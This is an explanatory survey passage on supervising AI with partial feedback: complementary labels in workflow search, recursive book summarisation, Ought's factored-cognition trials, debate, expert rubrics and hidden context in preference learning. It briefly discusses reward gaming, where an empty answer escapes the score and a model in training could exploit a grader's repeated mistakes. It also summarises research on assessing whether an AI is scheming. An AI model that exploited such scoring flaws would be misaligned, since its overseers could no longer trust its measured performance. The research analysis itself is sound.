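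### Scoring workflows with ruled-out options

Yin and colleagues again generated the complementary labels from known answers and tried two ways of scoring a workflow. The raw score is the share of questions on which the workflow avoids the ruled-out option. The corrected score is the accuracy estimated from that share using the formula from the previous section. If a workflow avoids the ruled-out option on 73 of 88 four-option questions, its raw score is 83% and its corrected score is 49%.

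This suits a search well because specialists only have to judge each question once. Their verdicts don't depend on any workflow's answers, so the same labels can be used to score every candidate.

The scores are coarse, though. Suppose one workflow is right on 50% of four-option questions and another on 45%. Suppose also that exactly one of them is right on a quarter of the questions, and that they give the same answer on the rest. On a validation set of 88 questions with full answers, the worse workflow would score higher about 15% of the time. If each question instead had only one randomly chosen wrong option ruled out, the worse workflow would score higher about 23% of the time and tie another 13%. A search could make progress with such scores, but it would choose the worse workflow more often.

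A search can also exploit flaws in the score. A workflow that returns no answer never chooses a ruled-out option, so it would get a perfect score unless the program counted missing answers as wrong. Yin and colleagues' prompt for AFlow says that a badly formatted answer will count as incorrect. A missing specialist would be harder to fix, because nobody could rule out one of the options, and the search would favour workflows that chose it too often.

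### Results on three benchmarks

Yin and colleagues ran both systems on GPQA, on Math-MC (the multiple-choice version of MATH) and on Medical Abstracts. They compared the resulting agents with seven hand-designed workflows:

- Chain-of-thought has the model write out its reasoning before answering.
- Self-consistency takes the most common of several reasoned answers.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own answer.
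- LLM Debate has several copies of a model argue.
- Step-back Abstraction asks for the relevant principles before the answer.
- Quality-Diversity combines deliberately varied answers.
- Role Assignment tells the model to answer as a particular kind of expert.

The agents from both systems beat all seven on every benchmark. Their accuracies on separate test questions were as follows.

| Benchmark | Validation questions | Test questions | ADAS, raw score | ADAS, corrected score | AFlow, raw score | AFlow, corrected score |
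|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88 | 458 | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Math-MC | 120 | 800 | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical Abstracts | 120 | 800 | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

Yin and colleagues used whichever score had worked better for each system and benchmark in the comparison with hand-designed workflows. This favors the search, especially ADAS, where the choice of score made a difference of 3.9 to 6.2 points. A hospital without the right answers would have to guess which score to use or collect more labels to find out.

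It is also unclear how well the results would repeat, because the paper gives one accuracy for each combination, with no repeated searches or margins of error. The limited number of test questions alone creates a standard error of about 2.3 points on GPQA and between 1 and 2 points on the other benchmarks. Results also vary from one search to the next. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025), three ADAS-style searches on multilingual maths averaged 41.2% on the test questions, with a spread of 4.8 points.

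Yin and colleagues don't name the model that ran the workflows. It was probably weaker than GPT-5-nano, which scored 59.5% on GPQA in their accuracy tests, 12 points more than the best agent from the search.

### Why the choice of score changed the agents

The corrected score always rises when the raw score rises, so the two scores rank workflows identically when given the same validation results. The final agents can therefore differ only if the searches produced different workflows or different validation results.

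One possible reason is that the ADAS meta agent reads the scores. It might redesign a workflow more radically if the score is 49% than if the same workflow is marked 83% and looks nearly finished.

In AFlow, the size of the gap between scores matters as well as the ranking. The program picks workflow $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j}\exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

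where $n$ is the number of workflows it is choosing from, $s_i$ is the workflow's score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which gives every workflow some chance, and $\alpha$ to 0.4.

With four options, the correction triples every gap between workflows' scores. If the scores are in percentage points, a workflow three points behind the leader gets 30% of the leader's weight in the second term. After the correction, it is nine points behind and gets 3%, so the search concentrates much more on the leader. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the same workflow gets 99% of the leader's weight before the correction and 96% after, so the correction hardly matters. In the experiments, AFlow's accuracy never differed by more than 0.4 points between the corrected and uncorrected scores.

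The differences could also be due to chance. Language models can give different outputs to the same prompt, so two searches with the same scoring rule can diverge after the first round.

Yin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the correction amplifies noise and therefore does harm when the signal is weak, as on GPQA. The correction does multiply the variance by $(K-1)^2$, where $K$ is the number of options, but it also multiplies the real differences between workflows by $K-1$, so a better workflow is no harder to recognise. Their explanation also fits the results poorly, because accuracy was highest on Math-MC, yet ADAS did better there with the raw score. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, and if it is correct, the differences of 4 to 6 points indicate how much results can vary from one ADAS search to the next.

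### The workflows the searches found

Yin and colleagues describe each system's best workflow on Medical Abstracts. The ADAS workflow makes two calls. The first extracts a numbered list of medical principles and mechanisms from the abstract, and the second uses the list as evidence to choose a disease category. The AFlow workflow writes a structured review of the abstract, generates several candidate answers from it, and selects the most consistent one.

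According to Yin and colleagues, such structures don't appear in the established baselines, and their emergence shows that complementary labels shape how an agent makes decisions. The evidence for this is weak. Step-back Abstraction, one of the seven baselines, also starts by listing principles, and self-consistency also chooses among several answers. ADAS normally starts with these baselines in its archive, and AFlow comes with ready-made parts for reviewing and combining answers. Zhang and colleagues found that AFlow built similar answer-combining workflows with ordinary labels, even when they removed the ready-made parts. The designing model may have used familiar techniques regardless of the labels.

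### Missing comparisons

The experiment compares searched agents with hand-designed ones, so it can't separate the effect of the complementary labels from the effect of searching. Running the same search with ordinary labels would have shown how much the partial feedback reduced accuracy, and running it with random scores would have shown how much the designing model could achieve without useful feedback. Yin and colleagues report neither test, even in their appendices.

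A search with random scores might do better than expected, because the designing model starts with a lot of information about good workflows. El and colleagues tested how much ADAS learns from its earlier attempts on four benchmarks with ordinary labels. In the standard version, the meta agent receives every earlier design and its score. In another version, it receives only the seven starting workflows and their scores, so it can't learn from earlier rounds. In both, the researchers chose the final agent by its score on a set of training questions.

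The standard version had an average test score of 52.2, compared with 55.9 for the version that ignored earlier attempts and 55.2 for the version that showed the meta agent only the seven best designs so far. The best starting workflow averaged 49.0. So most of the improvement came from proposing many workflows and picking a good one, and the standard archive of past scores seems to have hurt. On GPQA, the standard search scored 29.7%, no better than the best starting workflow's 30.0%.

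Choosing the final workflow still requires a useful score. In the standard GPQA searches, the best workflow averaged 32.3% on the training questions, but the top 15 averaged 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of these workflows barely functioned, and picking one at random would often have produced a bad agent. Complementary labels can probably filter out such failures. The missing comparison would have shown whether they can also identify the best of several good workflows as reliably as ordinary labels.

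Validation sets this small also make full answers practical to collect. For 120 four-option questions, asking the specialists in turn would take about 270 consultations instead of 120, and the search could then use the full answers to score every workflow. This only works when the options belong to different fields. Of the three benchmarks, only Medical Abstracts resembles the hospital's situation, because the options in GPQA and Math-MC are usually competing answers to a question within one field.

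## Judging book summaries without reading the book

Ruling out wrong answers works only when someone can list the possible answers, and nobody can list the possible summaries of a novel. Judging a summary also takes a long time if the judge has to read the book first. Labellers hired by OpenAI took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise whole books using feedback from people who each judged only a small part of the work.

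They used task decomposition, which means dividing a task into parts small enough for a person to do or judge. The method builds on iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In that scheme, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of a model, each answering a smaller question. Developers then train a new model to give the group's answers on its own, and copies of the new model help with even harder questions.

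Christiano and colleagues had tried this only on simple algorithmic tasks. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI called the book project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems act as people intend. The project simplified the original scheme by using a program to divide every book in the same way, so the model never had to decide what to ask.

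### From passages to a whole book

The program cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 450 words. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. An average book has about 200 passages, 20 summaries on the next level, and two more levels above those. Wu and colleagues call the structure a tree and each summarising job a node.

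A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it sees the text of those pages and the most recent summaries of pages 1 to 4. The models came from the GPT-3 family and could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, too few for a whole book. Many current models can take in a whole book, but that doesn't save the labeller any reading.

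### Labels for one node at a time

At each node, a labeller either writes a summary or compares two summaries from the model. Wu and colleagues first train the model to imitate the written summaries, then use the comparisons for RLHF.

Comparing summaries took labellers less time than writing them. For a single passage, a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Since labellers usually made three comparisons per passage, each took about 1.8 minutes in total, against 6.5 for a written summary. In a test on opening passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons also did better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

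The labeller judges a summary only against the text the model was given. Above the lowest level, that text consists of other summaries. If one of them names the wrong murderer, a summary that repeats the mistake still counts as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the underlying part of the book and use the lower summaries only as an aid. They chose the simpler method because their models could not take in enough text and checking against the book would have made the labellers' work harder.

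Rewards don't pass between nodes either. If the final summary can't explain the murder because a passage summary left out a clue, training doesn't penalise the passage summary. Doing so would require someone to judge the final summary against the book, which the method is designed to avoid.

### Training on the opening of each book

In the early rounds, labellers worked only on the first 10 to 13 passages of a book and then on the summary that combined them. Wu and colleagues call this part of the tree the first subtree. It covers about 6% of an average book, but a model trained only on first subtrees summarised whole books about as well as one trained on entire trees. On BookSum, a benchmark for book-length summaries, it scored slightly higher on word overlap with the reference summaries (43.2 against 41.5).

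This is probably because the nodes are all so similar. At every node, the model shortens either book text or a string of summaries, presented in the same format. The first subtree contains both kinds of input. Other tasks are less uniform. Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on climate policy, which might require one person to estimate the effect of reducing food waste and another to work out how countries could coordinate. Practice on one of those questions would probably help much less with the other.

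This carry-over also saves labelling time, because people label only a few nodes per book and the model fills in the rest. Wu and colleagues estimate that a whole-book label takes over 50 times as long as a label for one node, so in the time needed for 100,000 node labels, the labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. Labelling every node would lose this saving, because a tree has more than 200 nodes, and writing summaries for the 200 passages alone would take nearly 22 hours, longer than reading the book and summarising it.

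Another reason to start at the bottom was that whenever the model changes, so do its passage summaries, which are the inputs to the level above. A model that learned to combine an older model's summaries must then combine its own, which may contain different mistakes. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. They did not measure it systematically, but more training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor inputs made the labels worse too.

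The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor, with lower ratings at every level. Wu and colleagues considered several causes, including poor inputs and a bad choice of nodes to train on, but had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. Their results therefore give little support for having people label the upper levels, even though a judgement of the whole book has to be made there.

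### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads. They chose recent books because the model's original training had covered many older ones. When they gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

Two labellers read each book and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. The two agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better.

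According to OpenAI, the average human summary scored about 6, and the best model's average was significantly lower. Just over 5% of that model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, so roughly four-fifths got a 4 or below. Each model wrote three summaries per book, so the 5% that matched human quality is about six summaries out of 120. Still, the largest models trained with comparisons clearly beat those trained only to imitate written summaries.

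Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the summaries at individual nodes, as one would expect if errors build up. If each summary keeps an important fact intact 90% of the time, a fact that has to pass through four levels reaches the final summary only 66% of the time.

In a GPT-3 experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, decomposing arithmetic problems also helped, but it became less reliable as the number of steps grew. When the model worked through nested expressions one step at a time, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2% right.

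The book experiment has no equivalent of those direct answers because Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole-book labels. They believed that doing so would have been infeasible with simple methods. The ratings therefore show how far the model was from human readers, but not how much of that gap arose because labellers saw only part of the book.

### Facts that no single passage contains

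In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeller given only the same passage could easily have approved the summary.

The sample summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* contains a stranger mistake. The book's narrator, Finn, is dead and watches over her family and friends after a car crash. In the model's summary, the crash kills Finn's best friend Mo, who survives in the book, and Mo then attends a wedding at the end. Readers gave the summary 2 out of 7 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. Many passages of the book would look ordinary to someone who did not know that the narrator was a ghost.

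Labellers reported that the model's most common and serious problem was mixing up characters. The model also missed what mattered most. For example, one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues expect particular trouble with mysteries, where an early detail becomes important only later, and with feelings that build slowly. If a marriage sours over 30 chapters, each sign of resentment may seem too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book could miss its main theme.

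Nonfiction was easier for the model to summarize. The six nonfiction books in the test ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th out of 40 in the ratings of the model's summaries. This may be because nonfiction chapters depend less on each other, though the sample is small.

A better decomposition would let the system ask questions. If a character appears in chapter 2 but not in the summary of chapter 1, the system could ask who the character is, and a model that has read chapter 1 could answer. Wu and colleagues describe a general procedure that would allow this, in which a model chooses each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

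The researchers also tried a simpler method, using 100 questions about books and films. They included the question in the prompt at every node and asked the model to answer it or pass on relevant information. The final outputs answered 29 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This suggests that much of the missing information was in the passages, and the model had discarded it because nothing indicated that it would matter. The drawback is that every question requires another pass through the entire tree. The method also helps only if someone knows what to ask, which rules out questions about the souring marriage from a reader who hasn't noticed it.

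### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, had already tested decomposition on human volunteers to find out whether people can solve hard problems when each sees only a small piece. It called this subject factored cognition.

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each player had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. They solved 4 of 40 problems. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) estimates that one player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent 48 hours in total, about 72 minutes per problem, so on average they had about as much time as a single person would need.

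The time was unevenly spread, though, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought (2018) also acknowledged that some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone, and nobody ran a proper comparison with solo work, so it's hard to tell how many failures the relay caused.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that survived to the end. Nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole shift reading. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

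Ought also tried trees of questions, which are closer to the book project. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. They solved only a few, but Ought expected them to solve many or all with more time.

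By 2019, Ought had switched from dividing the work to dividing its evaluation. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music review said. Two experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge had to decide which expert's answer was honest, if necessary by asking more questions. One tree of questions ran for over two months and still had no answer after 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

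The next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), used small, fixed trees. An expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Several judges rated each step, and the claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

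| What the judges had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotes | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judges' estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row. With other rules, the 69% fell to 59% or 55%. The last two rows differ by about one claim, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra level helped. The method seemed cautious. With the best settings, it accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

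Under a less strict rule, nine false claims passed. In eight of those cases, the judges had overlooked that important evidence was missing. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were immature adults, but the evidence was spread over the text and didn't fit into a 200-character quote. Ought writes the problem as

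$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

where $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quote and $t$ the full text. The model made the same kind of mistake with the invitation to dance.

### Teaching models to divide the work

More recent training experiments let the model choose how to divide a task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a single model to split a problem, solve the parts and evaluate the results. Rewarding the model for solving the parts is not enough, because that reward doesn't measure whether it chose the right parts. The model also writes the criteria for judging each part. Training rewards these criteria separately from success at the task, because otherwise the model could raise its scores without improving its work.

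The added reward made little difference when the parts were nearly independent, but it helped when they depended on each other. This is encouraging for tasks like summarizing novels, where the fixed tree did worst.

*D-CORE* (2026) trains models to decompose tasks that require software tools, using examples they generate themselves rather than examples from a stronger model. But its prompts include reference solutions, which mattered most for getting good decompositions. It therefore shows that models can learn to divide work when someone has the right answers, but a labeller who hasn't read the book doesn't have them.

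Another approach keeps the weak judge but has models debate each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether the judge's verdicts can then serve as a training signal. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best when the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system was fixed. In all four games, however, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

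### When the parts are uncertain too

The book labellers could at least check a summary against the text in front of them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers a task where even the parts may be hard to judge. It examines the plan of having AI agents do most of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. Someone must eventually combine that research into one estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal.

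This question divides into smaller ones, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different, more capable model. Experts may disagree about that too, and they have no text to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that iterated amplification and similar methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. If a judge is wrong about an experiment's relevance, any safety assessment that relies on that judgment may also be wrong.

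Combining the parts is also difficult because their uncertainties are correlated. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million cases. But suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that they are all misleading if it is. The chance that all ten are misleading is then at least 10%, even though the chance for each study is still 20%.

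Studies can share such weaknesses because they use the same method or because the same AI model ran them. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, so an average over pairs, like the one in Kohli's formula for effective votes, could miss the dependence. Combining only a few key studies would be simpler, but people would then have to trust the agent that selected them.

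The narrator of *In an Instant* is dead, and a reader who assumes otherwise will misread passages throughout the book. If every labeller made the same natural assumption that the narrator was alive, checking 200 passage summaries one by one would not reveal the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of AI safety research. To find out, they suggest asking non-experts to judge tasks that normally only experts can judge, and whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways. Researchers would then use the experts' verdicts to measure how much each method of oversight helps.

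## Experts who each judge one quality or write part of the marking scheme

Each book labeller judged every quality of a small piece of text at once. Supervisors can also divide the work by quality, so that one checks the facts, another checks relevance and a third looks for important omissions. This would suit the stylist and the lawyer reviewing a translated contract, because neither would have to judge the other's subject. But somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts and notice problems that fall outside both specialties.

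### A separate reward model for each quality

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, a different team from the one that worked on book summaries, had crowdworkers mark errors in answers to factual questions. A small language model, T5-large, had written the answers from supplied passages. The workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support, and missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error and added up the scores:

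$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{relevance}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{facts}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{completeness}}$$

The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factual model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The first two give +1 for text without an error and −1 for text with one, and these scores are weighted by 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factual accuracy. One answer in the paper begins by claiming that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes. This is relevant but false, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, and scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Training can therefore discourage the first sentence without discouraging the second.

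For comparison, the same workers also chose between pairs of answers on overall quality, and the researchers trained a model on those choices with ordinary RLHF. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, workers preferred the answer from the model with three rewards 61 times and the other model's answer 49 times, with 90 ties, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The results for individual qualities were clearer. The model with three rewards made fewer errors of fact and relevance, and its answer was more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%.

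The overall-preference method was also a weak baseline. Its reward model agreed with the workers on only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model scored 70.9% on its own, narrower question. Wu, Hu and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to compare long answers on everything at once. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from separating the qualities, because the workers also marked where each error was. The same crowdworkers judged all three qualities, so the study didn't test the use of specialists.

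Language models have since become good enough to check answers directly against many written criteria, and much of this research has moved to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. An expert can write a criterion once, and a model can apply it to thousands of answers.

### How physicians' criteria become one score

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical example, in 2025. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. The 262 physicians who wrote the criteria came from many specialties, and each contributed only part of the marking scheme. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

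Suppose a man's calf became swollen and painful after a long flight, and he asks whether he can wait until Monday to see a doctor. A rubric for this case might look as follows.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to get medical care the same day | +10 |
| Names chest pain and breathlessness as reasons to call an ambulance | +8 |
| Explains that long flights raise the risk of blood clots | +4 |
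| Suggests ways to lower the risk on future flights | +3 |
| Recommends massaging the calf | −8 |

A model called the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the 25 positive points available. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 18/25, or 72%. If it also recommends massage, it gets 10/25, or 40%. An answer that never tells him to get care the same day but meets the other three positive criteria gets 15/25, or 60%.

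The score's accuracy depends on the grader's verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. The F1 for a verdict is high when the grader gives that verdict to most of the answers that deserve it and few that don't. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and for "not met", so a grader can't do well by favouring the more common verdict. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose it would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

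Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic, so the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement rose to 28% when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but it was no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of physicians judging cases in their own specialty, although they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

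The grader's result is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. The comparison covered only 34 widely used criteria that several physicians had agreed on, and left out the tens of thousands written for single conversations. Also, the mistakes of many physicians partly cancel out, while a single grader may repeat the same mistake on every answer, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

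### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and training made the above-average answers more likely. They tried having the judge check each criterion separately, with a program adding up the weighted points, and having it read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10.

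Language models wrote the rubrics for the main datasets, working from reference answers. But one experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which allowed a comparison with physicians' rubrics. The test used a separate set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. All three rubric methods in the table used the single rating.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
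| A judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did better than rubrics a model wrote unaided, but no better than rubrics it wrote from a reference answer. An expert's answer may therefore be as useful as an expert's criteria, but partial supervision is meant for cases where nobody can write a good answer. No physician read the trained model's answers. A model marked them against physicians' criteria, so the test measured much the same thing that the training rewarded.

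Mehta and colleagues, of the data-labelling company Surge AI, trained on criteria that experts had written for the purpose. One expert wrote each task and its rubric, and a second reviewed them. The researchers also tested each criterion on the judge model by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. This exposed some odd readings, such as the judge treating the phrase "his heart" as a breach of a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration.

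Training Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks, mostly business writing, scheduling and similar office work, raised the share of criteria it met on held-out tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. Qwen3-4B's scores also rose on two tests that other teams had built, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. These are large improvements from little data, but they come from a single training run, and models judged the responses.

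Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model on machine-written rubrics for comparison, but they cite a 2026 benchmark in which a judge was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with machine-written ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Gunjal and colleagues, whose best machine-written rubrics drew on reference answers.

Experts can contribute even less and still be useful. Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and used the criteria to train a small model to rewrite queries.

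Such criteria help partly because they can be used to rank failed attempts. If a model succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time and training compares eight attempts, all eight will fail 43% of the time. The model then learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, while a graded score can still favour the best failed attempt. The model trained with these criteria was up to 6% better than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards at getting a useful passage into the top three results. But its reward also included a check of the retrieved passages against known answers, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the experts.

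These experiments show that rubrics can be used to train a model. None of them trained a model on one expert's criteria alone, so they don't show that dividing the writing of a rubric among several experts works better than relying on the best of them.

### Judges with and without expert guidance

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested whether a capable model could work out experts' standards for itself. The task was to judge the quality of the sources that AI systems cite when they answer questions about the news. Experts defined six types of source and a separate flag for state-controlled outlets. The researchers, most of them at the evaluation company Forum AI, then refined an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' labels. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built a rival judge from a short description of the task and some examples,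 without any expert labels.

The guided judge was far better than Codex or Claude Code at spotting bad sources. On a test set of about 150 citations, its agreement with the experts was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. But even the guided judge's ratings of the sourcing of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings.

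Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. It also favoured the guided judge, because the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source and only that judge had learned them. An unguided judge with a sensible but different standard would have scored poorly. The result is good evidence that models don't arrive at a particular panel's standards without guidance, but weaker evidence that those standards are better. A fairer test would give the unguided agents the same labelled examples and measure how much the experts' written reasoning adds.

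### Raters with different unstated standards

The stylist and the lawyer cause more trouble if they compare whole translations and nobody records who made which comparison. The reward model then receives contradictory preferences without the reason for them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing reason hidden context, and they prove that a standard reward model responds to it by ranking options according to their Borda count, a voting rule. With $m$ options, the Borda count of option $a$ is, up to a rescaling that doesn't change the ranking,

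$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(\text{a rater prefers } a \text{ to } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give every option any score.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a medical question. Sixty of them care about accuracy and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 care about clarity and rank them B, C, A.

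| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to both B and C. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won. Every rater thinks C is worse than B, yet including C puts B ahead of A. B may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody decided to compromise, and the outcome depends on which other answers were in the pool. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that a language model has far more possible outputs than an election has candidates, and that these outputs change as the model learns.

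Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60 accuracy raters claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. The reward model also learns that C is better than B, which no rater believes.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose including this information reduces the benefit to 80% of users by one point each and increases it for the other 20% by twenty points each. Average benefit rises by 3.2 points, but the answer with the information loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower. Similarly, a pharmacist who rejects an answer because it recommends a lethal dose may count for no more than a colleague who prefers that answer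 for its tone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. A reward model does rank options by average benefit when the hidden differences affect every option alike, as with ordinary random noise.

The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

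To address this, they have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters used different standards. Choosing responses by the low end of the range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. If the developers know which standard each rater used, they can instead train a separate reward model for each standard, as Wu, Hu and colleagues did, but then they have to choose how much weight to give each model.

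### Who sets the weights

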